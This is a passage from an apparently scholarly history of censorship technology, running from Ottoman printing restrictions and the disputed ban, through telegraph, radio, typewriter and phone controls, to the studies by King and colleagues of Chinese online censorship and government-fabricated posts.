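| −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.67 | Cap at θ = 2 |
| −1.2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | Ban |

*Revenue in multiples of β₀S₀. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the formula applies γ even when nobody uses the technology.*

In the middle row, the ruler's cap reduces society's output to two thirds of its potential. In the bottom row, the ban reduces it to one third, and the ruler is still better off than under free use.

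Restrictions also cost money to enforce. Coşgel and colleagues subtract this cost, C(θ), from revenue, which in most cases makes a cap or a ban less attractive. They suggest that the Ottomans kept the cost low by restricting a script instead of particular titles, so officials didn't have to read the books.

### Why guns and not books

Coşgel and colleagues think that γ was strongly negative for printing because the sultans relied heavily on the ulema, the empire's religious scholars. The ulema gave the Friday sermon in the sultan's name, and their rulings could raise his income directly. Ebussuud, the chief jurist under Süleyman I in the sixteenth century, ruled that the tithe, literally a tenth of the crop, could go as high as half. The ulema's authority came partly from teaching in person. A student read a text aloud to a teacher and could pass it on only once the teacher was satisfied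 that the student understood it. Cheap books would have let people learn without a teacher.

Firearms had the opposite effect, because they helped the sultans conquer land, which added to the output they could tax, and made soldiers better at collecting taxes. Soldiers did much of the collecting. In registers from 1603–4, almost two thirds of the tax farmers, who collected taxes under contract to the state, came from the military. The janissaries began to use firearms within a few decades of the Ottomans' first encounter with them in the 1380s.

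On this account, European rulers accepted the press quickly because they depended less on the clergy. Kings had been gaining power at the Church's expense since the late thirteenth century, and universities had taken over much of book production from monasteries. Suppression would also have been harder in Europe, since a printer in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory.

By the eighteenth century the Ottoman ulema had lost some of their influence. A few families had captured the top posts, and half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from 11 families. The sultans came to rely more on local notables, who collected taxes, maintained public buildings and pursued bandits. The notables' standing came from land, family and local ties, so printed books did not threaten it, and γ in the model moved towards zero. Coşgel and colleagues add that demand for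 books had probably also grown, though they have no direct data on it.

The account is coherent, but nobody has measured γ. Coşgel and colleagues infer it from the history of the ulema, and a theory that lets γ change over time can fairly easily fit a ban in one century and a licence in another. The contrast with firearms also has a simpler explanation, which is that the state bought guns for its own army, whereas a printer had to find private customers.

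### The missing decree

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, Schwartz (2017) traced the story that Ottoman sultans banned printing to its origin and concluded that the sources do not support it. According to the story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1483 or 1485, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, with death as the penalty. Many histories repeat it, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has used it in the dispute over who should control AI.

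Blair (2023), a historian who had taught Schwartz, retraced the search at a session in tribute to Schwartz. Historians had mentioned four decrees, but Schwartz could find evidence for only two. One was the licence of 1727. In the other, from 1588, Murad III told his officials to protect two European merchants from people who kept seizing their printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Neither decree is a ban, although Titleman still describes the one from 1588 as a ban on importing the Quran. The translation that Pearse reproduces contains no such ban.

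Schwartz traced the supposed ban to a 1584 book by André Thevet, a French priest who had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic. Thevet wrote, without giving evidence, that Bayezid and Selim had forbidden the Turks to use printed books, on pain of death. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count, was far better informed, since he spoke Turkish and had lived among the janissaries as a prisoner of war. He wrote that the Turks did not print their books, but that the common belief in a prohibition was wrong. In the late eighteenth century, an official of the French royal library cited Selim's order of 1515 from manuscript notes that nobody has found since. Schwartz suspected that the official's real source was Thevet.

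The story of the ban lasted because very different people found it useful. European writers could cite it as proof of Eastern backwardness. Nineteenth-century Ottoman and Arab historians wanted to present the arrival of printing as the start of a modern age, and they used its history to argue for limiting religion's influence. Ahmed Cevdet Pasha, the first Ottoman to write on the subject, thought his countrymen had valued printing from the start but a religious faction had held it back. In the twentieth century, the historian Bernard Lewis, whose work also appeared in Arabic, gave the story new authority.

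Coşgel and colleagues concede that nobody has authenticated the decree. They recount a 1916 objection that a writer who had reported the ban five years earlier could not have seen the original, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts issued before 1553. The objection weakens the case for the ban, but the lack of a document is weak evidence against it, since a real decree from 1485 would probably be missing too.

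The evidence for a restriction on minority printers using Arabic type is much stronger than the evidence for an empire-wide ban on printing by Muslims. Sabev cites the French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the 1540s and reported that Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. A Jewish book collector, Jacob Roman, wrote in 1634 that nobody printed in Arabic type there "because the Turks do not want it". Coşgel and colleagues also point to the wording of the 1727 decree, in which the sultan promises that printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". Pearse concludes that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form. But the decree does not refer to an earlier prohibition, and a rule against Jewish printers using the script of the Quran would not show that the same rule applied to Muslims. A custom or local order that applied to minority printers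 seems fairly likely.

### Buyers, scribes and type

Schwartz objected to asking why the Ottomans did not print, because the question treats Europe's experience as the norm. Ayalon replies that comparison is legitimate as long as historians watch for this bias, and he continues to ask the question.

Few Muslims may have wanted printed books. Antoine Galland, a French scholar who was in Istanbul in the 1670s, saw a bookseller struggle to sell a printed edition of Avicenna's medical textbook, although manuscripts of it cost far more. The Medici press in Rome had printed the edition in 1593, and an eighteenth-century inventory still listed 810 unsold copies, along with 1,967 of an Arabic commentary on Euclid. These sales are an imperfect guide to demand, since buyers may have distrusted foreign editions, which were often full of mistakes. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at only 2 or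 3 percent even around 1800, though Ayalon points out that Europe was also mostly poor and illiterate when printing took off there. Still, weak demand would help explain what he finds most puzzling, that so little followed once the sultan and the ulema had consented. Coşgel and colleagues instead blame the terms of the licence, which gave two men a monopoly and kept them out of religious publishing.

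Marsigli's explanation was that the Turks wanted to protect their copyists, who numbered 80,000 or 90,000 in Istanbul by his count, depending on the version of his report. Scribes in Paris had also fought printing, but they delayed it by only about 20 years. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) argues that scholars and calligraphers took part in Ottoman printing instead of fighting it. Scholars checked Müteferrika's proofs, and senior ulema were prominent among those who revived the press after his death. Their involvement casts doubt on the idea that printing threatened them, though it is little evidence of what their predecessors thought in 1500.

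Arabic type was also hard to make and use. The letters join, and most change shape according to their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type than for the Latin alphabet. European printers were using Arabic type by 1514, but their pages had to compete with fine handwriting. Lithography, which can reproduce a handwritten page, later removed much of the difficulty. The first officially approved Ottoman edition of the Quran, in 1874, was a lithograph. Hand copying remained the dominant way of reproducing texts in the empire until the late nineteenth century, according to Shafir's *The Order and Disorder of Communication* (2024).

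### What a writer can claim

In the model, a ruler can gain by restricting a technology that weakens the people who keep a population obedient, even though everyone else loses. That logic does not depend on Ottoman history, but without the decree, the Ottoman press is a poor example of the outcome in which γ is below −1. Even with the decree, it would be a poor example of a ban on the tool itself, because Jewish printers were working in the capital within about ten years of Bayezid's supposed order.

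The licence of 1727 looks more like a cap on the use of the press. It did not cover religious books, which probably had the largest market and so were among the most valuable uses of the press. But if the partners chose to leave them out, even this interpretation is uncertain.

Low demand also makes it harder to infer the sultan's motives from the lack of presses. If γ is again −0.5 but printing could raise output by only half (θ* = 1.5), the threshold for free use becomes about −0.67, and the ruler leaves printers alone. There would still be few presses, because there was little to gain from opening one.

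The Ottoman government tolerated presses that used scripts other than Arabic from 1493, but outsiders reported a rule against using Arabic type. The first licence for printing in Turkish excluded religious works. This evidence does not establish that the sultans banned the printing press for three centuries, and none of this research shows that a lack of printing kept them in power. The evidence of religious censorship is much stronger. Documents from the 1820s, cited by Sabev, show that officials burned imported Christian books. In 1825 the government ordered that New Testaments in Turkish be returned to the sender if they were still at customs, and burned if they had already reached readers or the book market.

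## Telegraph, radio and copying machines

Telegraph and radio messages could not be seized at customs and burned, as imported New Testaments were in the Ottoman Empire, so governments controlled the equipment needed to send and receive messages. In France, for example, an 1837 law gave the state a monopoly on all long-distance signalling.

### The French telegraph law of 1837

France opened a telegraph line between Paris and Lille in 1794, long before the electric telegraph. The line was a chain of towers with movable wooden arms. An operator set the arms in a coded position, and the next operator read it through a telescope and copied it. The government used the growing network for its own dispatches, but no law stopped other people from building towers.

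From 1834, two financiers in Bordeaux, the brothers François and Joseph Blanc, bribed an operator in Tours to slip extra signals into official messages sent through the state's telegraph towers. The signals showed which way government bonds had moved in Paris, days before the news arrived by coach. The brothers were tried in 1837 but escaped serious punishment because private signalling was not a crime.

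That May, Parliament made it a crime to transmit signals from one place to another without permission, by telegraph or any other means. Offenders faced a month to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs, and the courts had to order the equipment demolished.

Press licensing had let approved printers work for private customers, but the French law banned all private telegraph messages, whatever their content. The ban was easy to enforce because nobody had to read the messages and signal towers are hard to hide, but it left French merchants without fast news. The law was broad enough to cover the electric telegraph too, which officials began testing between Paris and Rouen in 1845. A law of 1850 let the public send messages over the state's wires if they proved their identity, though the telegraph office could still refuse a message in the interest of public order or morals.

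The Kingdom of Sardinia made a similar rule in June 1853. According to *La législation télégraphique*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the rule reserved telegraph lines for the government, except under special agreements with railway companies, and punished violations with a fine or up to a year in prison. These monopolies gave governments faster news than their opponents had, but did not always keep rulers in power. Louis-Philippe, who was king when France passed its law, lost his throne to a revolution in 1848.

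### Why radio was easier to control than print

Regular radio broadcasting began around 1920, and within a few years most governments required some form of licence for it. This was partly because two stations that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so even a government with no interest in censorship has to decide who may transmit. Printers never had this problem, since one press does not stop another from working.

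A transmitter also reveals its position whenever it operates. Police can take a bearing on the signal from two places and locate the transmitter where the lines cross. The printers of the Marprelate satires could keep moving their press to avoid discovery, but police can soon find a station that broadcasts every evening.

One transmitter can also serve a large area, so a country needs few of them. According to *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers in 1994 but only two national radio stations. One of the stations had a 1,000-watt main transmitter on a mountain and a 100-watt one in the capital. Many rural people could not read, and radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans.

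A government that controls such a station can keep its opponents off the air and reach the whole country at once. Listeners know that their neighbours are hearing the same message, which, on Kuran's account of revolutions, can change what people expect of one another. But radio signals cross borders, so a ruler who controls every transmitter at home may still have to deal with foreign broadcasts.

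### German radio before and after 1933

Two opposed governments used Germany's radio network within a few years of each other, which makes the country an unusually good test of what control of radio achieves. The Weimar Republic, the democracy that followed the First World War, supervised broadcasting and at first kept most politics off the air. Around 1929 it introduced political news that favoured the government. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations campaigned for the Nazis.

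| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Government in charge of radio |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | Weimar coalition, little political news |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | Weimar cabinet, pro-government news |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | Franz von Papen's conservative cabinet |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | Papen's cabinet |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | Hitler's cabinet |

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) estimates radio's effect by comparing voting in places with better and worse reception, which depends on the distance to a transmitter and the terrain in between. The national totals can't show this effect because so much else was happening, including mass unemployment. Comparing people who owned a radio with people who didn't would not help much either, since the owners were richer and more likely to live in cities.

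"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" found that the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with access to radio while the Weimar government broadcast political news. This effect reversed during the campaign for the March 1933 election, the last in which other parties could compete, after about five weeks of pro-Nazi broadcasts. Radio then helped the party enrol new members as it consolidated the dictatorship. Once the Nazis were secure, their broadcasts also led ordinary people to commit more antisemitic acts and denounce more Jews to the authorities. These effects were strongest where antisemitism had a long history. Where it had been weak, the propaganda had the opposite effect.

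The reversal is the most convincing part of the study. The hills and transmitters stayed where they were, so a permanent difference between places with good and bad reception would not easily explain an effect that reversed when the government changed. But Hitler's appointment also gave the Nazis command of the police, and their stormtroopers beat up opponents throughout that campaign. If the violence was worse in places with good reception, some of its effect could be mistaken for an effect of radio.

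Even where the republic's radio worked against the Nazis, it only slowed their rise. Their share of the vote grew from 2.6 to 37.3 percent while others controlled the stations. The republic had also built a radio network that any government could control, and Papen's cabinet centralized it further in 1932, a few months before Hitler took power.

### Cheap sets and forbidden stations

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, called radio "the most important instrument of mass influence that exists anywhere" (quoted in Yanagizawa-Drott). To reach more listeners, his ministry urged manufacturers to jointly produce the People's Receiver, a plain set that went on sale in August 1933 for 76 Reichsmarks, about half the price of comparable models. A smaller set followed in 1938 at 35 Reichsmarks. The number of licensed radio households rose from just over 4 million at the start of 1933 to more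 than 10 million in 1939.

Unlike rulers who licensed printing presses, the Nazis wanted a radio in every home, because they controlled German broadcasting. The cheap sets were weak and picked up the nearest German station much better than any other, but many could also receive foreign stations after dark, and nothing in the sets blocked them.

On the first day of the Second World War the government therefore made it a crime to listen to foreign stations, usually punished with prison. Anyone who deliberately spread news from these stations that could weaken Germany's resistance risked death in serious cases. The heaviest penalty was for telling other people, as one would expect if the government feared shared knowledge more than private doubt. The police could not know what families listened to at home, so they depended heavily on neighbours and relatives to inform on one another. Many Germans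 listened to the BBC anyway, with the volume low.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

The best-known estimate of the effects of hostile broadcasting comes from Rwanda, where members of an extremist movement called Hutu Power set up Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. In April 1994, after the assassination of Rwanda's president, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government, and RTLM became in effect the new government's broadcaster. By July, soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM's broadcasters called Tutsi cockroaches and made clear that the government would not punish the killers. They also threatened Hutu who refused to take part, whom they treated as accomplices of the enemy.

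Yanagizawa-Drott wanted to know how much of the killing would have happened without the station. The extremists may have put the main transmitter where they expected the most support, so a simple comparison of places with and without reception could mislead. But Rwanda is so hilly that a hilltop can block the signal to one village while the next village receives it clearly. He fed the positions of the transmitters and a digital map of the terrain into software that radio engineers use. It predicted reception for squares of 90 by 90 metres, and from these predictions he calculated the share of each village that the signal covered.

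To measure participation he counted the people whom Rwanda's local gacaca courts later prosecuted. There were about 77,000 cases of organised violence, mostly by militias, and more than 430,000 cases of violence by individuals. For 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages he then estimated

log(h) = βr + controls + commune effect + error,

where h is the number of people prosecuted in a village and r is the share of the village with reception. The controls include distance to the transmitter and altitude. The commune effect means that the estimate compares villages only with others in the same small district, so that what is left to explain r is mostly the accident of which hill stands in the way.

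For both kinds of violence combined, β was about 0.5, which means that a village with full coverage had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than one with none. Few neighbouring villages differ that much in coverage. A more typical difference of one standard deviation raised prosecutions by 12 to 13 percent.

The signal also affected villages without reception. A one standard deviation increase in the share of people within ten kilometres who had reception raised militia violence in a village by almost 48 percent. Violence by individuals did not spread in this way. Yanagizawa-Drott cites interviews with perpetrators that suggest the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then went to nearby villages to recruit in person.

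Adding up the effects nationwide, he attributes about 51,000 of the prosecuted perpetrators, or 10 percent, to RTLM. Around 22,000 of them took part in militia violence, 6,000 because of reception in their own village and 16,000 because of reception in nearby villages.

There is also some sign of a threshold. Militia violence hardly changed as coverage rose from a low level, then increased sharply once most of a village could hear the station. Granovetter's crowd model predicts such a jump if people join in when they think enough others will. The margins of error are wide, though, and the data can't distinguish this explanation from others.

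Coverage by Radio Rwanda, the government's older and less extreme station, had no detectable effect on prosecutions, which suggests that RTLM's content mattered, not just access to a radio. Prosecutions are an imperfect record of who killed, so Yanagizawa-Drott also used a household survey from 1999–2000. Mothers in villages with RTLM reception had lost more children, especially sons, and men and boys had been the killers' main targets.

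The study measures where people could hear RTLM and has no data on who listened. In the 1991 census, an average of 34 percent of households in these communes owned a radio. Others could listen at a neighbour's house or a bar, but we don't know how many did. The political scientist Scott Straus objects that the messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, on the political science site Good Authority, discusses his objection in connection with an earlier draft of the study. An estimate based on differences between villages cannot rule out Straus's argument, because all of them were in the same war. The same broadcasts in a peaceful country might have produced no killing. The estimate also leaves about 90 percent of the perpetrators unexplained by radio.

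### West German television in the East

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that West German television made East Germans more content with communist rule. Most East Germans could watch it, in their own language, and it regularly reported what their government was hiding. If propaganda on a ruler's own station helps the ruler, we might expect foreign broadcasts to do harm, and East Germany seemed a clear case.

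They too relied on geography. The district of Dresden, in the south-east, was too far from the western transmitters and had hills in the way. Of the people surveyed there, 64 percent never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in seven other districts. An East German institute for youth research, whose findings the regime had kept secret, ran the survey between November 1988 and February 1989. The 3,564 respondents, mostly teenagers and young adults, filled in unmarked forms in groups and put them in a sealed urn.

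Viewers and non-viewers gave almost the same answers about the regime. That comparison means little, because people who disliked the regime may have gone out of their way to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared districts:

effect of watching = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden).

If average support were 0.13 points higher outside Dresden than in it, and 65 more people in every 100 watched outside Dresden, the effect of watching would be 0.13 ÷ 0.65, or 0.2 points. This is the effect on people who watched if they could get a signal and didn't otherwise. They made up about 62 percent of those in the survey.

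The method works only if Dresden had no other reason to be discontented. The district looked similar to others on 24 measures, from housing to pollution, and had voted much like them in 1946, before television arrived. East Germans also rarely moved house, so few could have left Dresden to get better reception.

Watching West German television raised agreement with three statements of loyalty by about 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, after adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations. Kern and Hainmueller put the average increase at 11 to 15 percent. An earlier survey, from 1984, gave similar results, as did a comparison with Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception.

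Kern and Hainmueller attribute this to entertainment. East Germans had few ways to spend an evening, and viewers told the state's own researchers that they wanted more entertainment and less politics. Watching western television raised satisfaction with leisure by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller also tested whether news of crime and unemployment had put viewers off the West. Attachment to West Germany fell slightly, but the result was not quite statistically significant.

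Requests to emigrate fit the same pattern. People who applied for an exit visa could lose their jobs, so an application was a credible sign of discontent. In 1988 Dresden had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within the Dresden district, counties with no western signal had about twice the application rate of counties with at least some signal.

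By then East German officials had begun to see a benefit in Western broadcasts. In the 1960s communist youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west. In the 1980s residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, and local party officials asked their superiors to leave it alone, reporting that people were more content and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. The local officials had reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to keep the dish. But in August 1988 the party leadership removed almost all restrictions on private dishes.

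The Berlin Wall fell fifteen months later. This limits what we can conclude from the survey, though it does not refute it. A few tenths of a point of extra contentment evidently was not enough to save the regime, and young people's answers may not represent their parents'. Some respondents may also have hidden their opinions, but this would distort the result only if it was more common in one place than another.

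Many writers have argued that western television spread the 1989 revolution by showing East Germans that others were demonstrating. Kern rejected this in a later article, summarised in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019), however, uses surveys from 1989 to show that the regime's heavy disinformation that year turned people against it if they could watch western television and see that it was lying. These findings can all be true, since a foreign soap opera may calm viewers in a quiet year, while foreign news in a crisis shows them that their own government is lying. The 2019 finding also suggests that censorship is risky when people can check it against another source.

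### Jamming and wired radio

In 1948 the Soviet Union began to jam the Voice of America and the BBC by broadcasting noise on their frequencies. It eased the jamming during periods of better relations with the West. But it jammed Radio Liberty, an American-funded station in the languages of the Soviet peoples, from its first broadcasts in 1953 until late 1988.

Jamming is expensive because shortwave signals come from far away and cover a huge area, while a local jammer covers only a town. American officials considered jamming RTLM from an aircraft in May 1994 but decided against it, partly because each hour of flying would cost about $8,500. In Soviet city centres the noise could make a station impossible to follow, but it was often weaker in the countryside, where people listened at their summer cottages. Jamming is an example of friction, a form of censorship that makes information slower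 or harder to get without blocking it completely.

Soviet planners used a more thorough method, wired radio. A loudspeaker on the wall of a flat received its programme through a cable from a relay station. It had a volume knob but no tuning dial, so listeners could hear only the state's programme. These speakers were much cheaper than radio sets and far outnumbered them when Germany invaded in June 1941. The government then ordered people to hand in their radios for the rest of the war but let them keep the speakers.

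The Soviet Union was so large that Moscow needed shortwave radio as well as wires to reach distant regions. After the war, Soviet factories made millions of sets that could receive shortwave, and these sets also picked up the BBC.

### Typewriters, photocopiers and samizdat

Radio let people hear forbidden news, but they had to copy a long text to pass it on. Soviet institutions kept photocopiers in locked rooms, where an operator logged each job and an official had to approve it. Offices, laboratories and publishers lost time because of these rules, and the government relaxed them only in 1989.

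Typewriters were harder to lock up, since writers, students and small offices needed them. Soviet dissidents used them to produce samizdat ("self-publishing"), banned texts that people copied by hand or typewriter and passed on. A typist loaded several sheets of thin paper with carbon paper in between and struck the keys hard. If one session gave five readable copies and each reader typed five more, five copies became 25 and then 125, with no press for the police to find. In practice, many readers made no copies, and the bottom carbon copies were very faint.

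The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a Moscow samizdat bulletin on arrests and trials, lasted from 1968 into the early 1980s. Readers with news gave it to the person who had handed them their copy, who passed it back along the chain to the editors, so nobody needed to know more than one or two others in the chain. Radio Liberty broadcast many samizdat texts back to the Soviet Union, where far more people could hear them than had ever held a copy.

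Romania went further than the Soviet Union in trying to control typewriters. In March 1983 Ceaușescu's government issued a decree on typewriters and copying machines. Radio Free Europe's *Situation Report* (1983) on Romania listed the restrictions within weeks. From 28 April, owners had to register their typewriters with the police, according to the Time essay *The Last Page in the Typewriter* (1983). The official purpose was to stop people from typing anti-communist leaflets.

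Registration helped the police because each typewriter has its own pattern of worn and slightly crooked letters, so an officer with a sample of its type could match a leaflet to the machine's owner. This also explains the yearly inspection. An account from the 1980s in the collection of the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media describes Romanians taking their machines to the police station to show that nobody had tampered with the keys. Shops did not sell typewriters, and owners had to explain every year why they needed one, according to the Associated Press in *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014).

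Like the English rules on presses, Romania's rules regulated the tool. But they applied to any household with a typewriter, not just to a small trade, and the police kept records they could use to identify the author of a single page.

Romania had less samizdat than other communist countries. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* attributes this to the most repressive political police in the region and describes the typewriter register as one of the police's methods. We can't tell how much the register contributed, because people also feared informers, house searches and prison. The register didn't stop everyone. In a village in eastern Romania, Ion Bugan and his wife typed leaflets against Ceaușescu at night on an unregistered typewriter and buried it in the garden between sessions. In 1983 Radu Filipescu, an engineer in Bucharest, printed leaflets on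 a homemade device and put them in letterboxes. He received a ten-year sentence.

The register did not protect Ceaușescu in the end either. He had made it hard for Romanians to copy a page, but Romania had stopped jamming foreign radio in 1963, so millions of them could hear the same report on the same evening. In December 1989 many people learned from foreign radio that soldiers had fired on protesters in the city of Timișoara. Within days the crowd in Bucharest was jeering Ceaușescu.

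### North Korea's radios and phones

North Korea has tried to close both routes. Radios sold legally there come fixed to the state's stations, and officials seal the tuning mechanism and inspect it. Owners of imported sets must have them altered the same way. Many homes also have a Soviet-style wired loudspeaker. People break the seals or buy smuggled sets, and stations in South Korea broadcast to them at night, but nobody outside the country can count the listeners.

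Mobile phones and computers were harder to control because each of them can write, copy and play files. North Korean engineers responded by building controls into the software. Researchers who examined the country's Red Star operating system in 2015 found that it added a hidden mark to documents and media files, even if the user only plugged in a memory stick that held them. The mark contained the computer's serial number in coded form, so an investigator who seized a file could trace the machines it had passed through. It served the same purpose as the type samples used to trace leaflets in Romania, but nobody had to visit a police station to provide it. North Korean tablets and phones are more restrictive, and open a file only if the government has signed it electronically or the user made it on that same device.

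In 2025 the BBC reported on a North Korean smartphone that Daily NK, a news organisation based in Seoul, had smuggled out the year before. When a user typed the ordinary South Korean name for South Korea, the phone replaced it with "puppet state". Women in South Korea use *oppa*, a word for an older brother, for a boyfriend too. The phone changed it to "comrade" and displayed a warning that *oppa* was only for siblings. Every five minutes the phone took a screenshot and saved it in a folder that the user could not open but the authorities presumably could.

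A censor with a radio jammer or a typewriter register acts on a text that somebody has already written, whereas this phone alters a sentence before the writer has finished it, in a message that may be meant for one person. This control is far more intimate than the others, and software can apply it to every phone of the same model at almost no extra cost. Much of it is still crude. The substitutions follow a fixed list, so everyone gets the same correction, and the user sees the word change on the screen and so learns which word the government objects to. Researchers elsewhere have tested whether AI writing assistants change what people think, but nobody has been able to test whether these substitutions do so in North Korea.

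## Censorship on the internet before chatbots

North Korea can control what its phones do partly because it keeps almost everyone off the global internet. China let its people online, and by 2013 about 618 million were using the internet. They were posting around 100 million messages a day on Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, and China had more than a thousand other social media sites. England's licensers had read manuscripts before they were printed, but Chinese officials could not read all these posts in advance. They mostly let people publish first, then controlled information by deleting posts, making foreign websites hard to reach and adding official material.

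The Chinese government leaves most of the deleting to the companies that run the sites, and can fine them or shut them down. King and colleagues report that a single site may employ up to 1,000 censors. Like the Stationers' Company, these companies enforce censorship for the government and benefit in return. The Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, keeps out Facebook and Twitter, so their Chinese equivalents face far less competition.

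### Which posts disappeared

Many Chinese sites rejected posts that contained banned words, but users easily got around these filters. To refer to the official goal of a "harmonious society", for example, they wrote "river crab", which sounds nearly the same as "harmonious" in Chinese. The sites also employed people to read posts after publication and delete the objectionable ones, usually within a day.

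For their 2013 study, King and colleagues built a system that copied posts before censors could delete them. It downloaded posts on 85 topics from 1,382 sites during the first half of 2011, then checked repeatedly whether they were still there. The team could easily tell deletions from technical faults because the sites replaced deleted posts with notices, some showing Jingjing and Chacha, the internet police's cartoon mascots. The team collected about 3.7 million posts and analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

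Censors deleted about 13 percent of posts overall. The researchers had graded the topics by political sensitivity beforehand, but the grades predicted deletion poorly. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16 or 17 percent on the others. Timing turned out to matter more. The team found 87 sudden bursts of posting, identified the event behind each one and calculated

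censorship magnitude = share deleted during the burst − share deleted on the same topic at other times.

The average was 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. An event counted as having collective-action potential if it involved an offline protest or crowd, concerned people who had organised one before, or touched on a nationalist grievance that had previously led to protests.

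King and colleagues then compared posts that supported the government with posts that criticised it. During three events with collective-action potential (the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou), censors deleted about 80 percent of both kinds. On three policy topics, they deleted about 10 percent of both. Censors left up a post that called a city government "shameless with greed" and accused all its officials of keeping mistresses, but soon deleted one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for demolished homes. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, they also deleted many posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it had sent crowds out to buy salt.

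Pornography and criticism of the censors themselves were the exceptions. Censors deleted both heavily at all times.

This is what we would expect if the government fears coordination more than bad news. The category is broad, though. Ai Weiwei's arrest fell into it because he had organised people before, but he was also one of the government's best-known critics, so censors had two reasons to suppress talk of his arrest. It is harder to explain why censors deleted posts that took the government's side if their aim was to suppress criticism. The data also leave out everything that people were too frightened to write.

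### Testing the censors with new posts

The 2013 method could detect only posts that had appeared online, however briefly. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts submitted their own posts to see which ones sites blocked before publication. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote all the posts, some supporting the government and some opposing it, using the same keywords on both sides. The researchers assigned the posts to accounts at random so that differences in treatment would reflect a post's content rather than the account that sent it.

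Four of the events had collective-action potential, including a Tibetan woman's self-immolation and a village protest over farmland taken for a golf course. Writing about one of these events instead of another current topic raised a post's chance of being censored by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or opposed the government made almost no difference.

The researchers also looked for the limits of the pattern. Censors were no harsher on posts about a large protest in Hong Kong, outside the mainland, or about a protest that had spread only online, than on ordinary posts. In December 2013 President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns in a Beijing restaurant, which prompted many posts on subjects from house prices to the lack of elections. The team collected 82,280 of them. Censors deleted 18 percent of those that criticised Xi and 14 percent of those that supported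 him, a difference within the margin of error.

Prior licensing had survived in an automated form. Software on 66 of the 100 sites held back at least some posts for review. It caught 40 percent of all submissions, and 63 percent of those never appeared. But the software mostly matched keywords, so it could hold back a post praising the campaign against corruption because the post contained the word "corruption". It was slightly more likely to hold back posts that supported the government.

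Government-run sites held back the most posts and private sites held back the fewest. King and colleagues suggest that a government employee could lose their job over one dangerous post, while a private site wanted to publish as much as possible to attract users. Roger L'Estrange had seen a similar conflict of interest among the booksellers who were supposed to police the English press.

King and colleagues set up a social media site in China that nobody else could use, to see the censorship system from the inside. They bought standard forum software and asked the supplier's support staff how to stay within the rules. The software came with no filter switched on, but the owner could choose to hold posts by keyword, user or time of day. Different sites chose different settings, which explains why earlier researchers had found conflicting lists of banned words. The staff advised hiring two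 or three censors for every 50,000 users. King's team estimated from this ratio that companies across China employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

### Posts written by the government

Many people in China believed that the government also paid large numbers of people to argue with its critics online. They called these commenters the "50-cent party", after the supposed fee for each post. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from these emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017).

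More than 200 government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus, produced nearly all of these posts, and there was no sign of a 50-cent fee. The writers rarely argued with anyone. About 80 percent of the posts were what King and colleagues call cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary heroes and patriotic slogans. The posts came in bursts, including more than 18,000 around Qingming, the spring festival for honouring the dead, when some people remember those killed in the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the office reported the same evening that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects like local economic growth.

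The study is best known for its estimate that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year. King and colleagues reached this number in four steps.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhanggong, one year | 30,215 leaked posts × (1,031 ÷ 202) | 154,216 posts |
| Rate in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ 290,446 internet users | 0.531 posts per user |
| Jiangxi province | 0.531 × about 20 million internet users | 10.65 million posts |
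| China | (10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million users) × 617.58 million users | 448 million posts |

The first step adjusts for posts missing from the leak. The researchers found 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for this work, and 202 of them appeared in the leaked emails.

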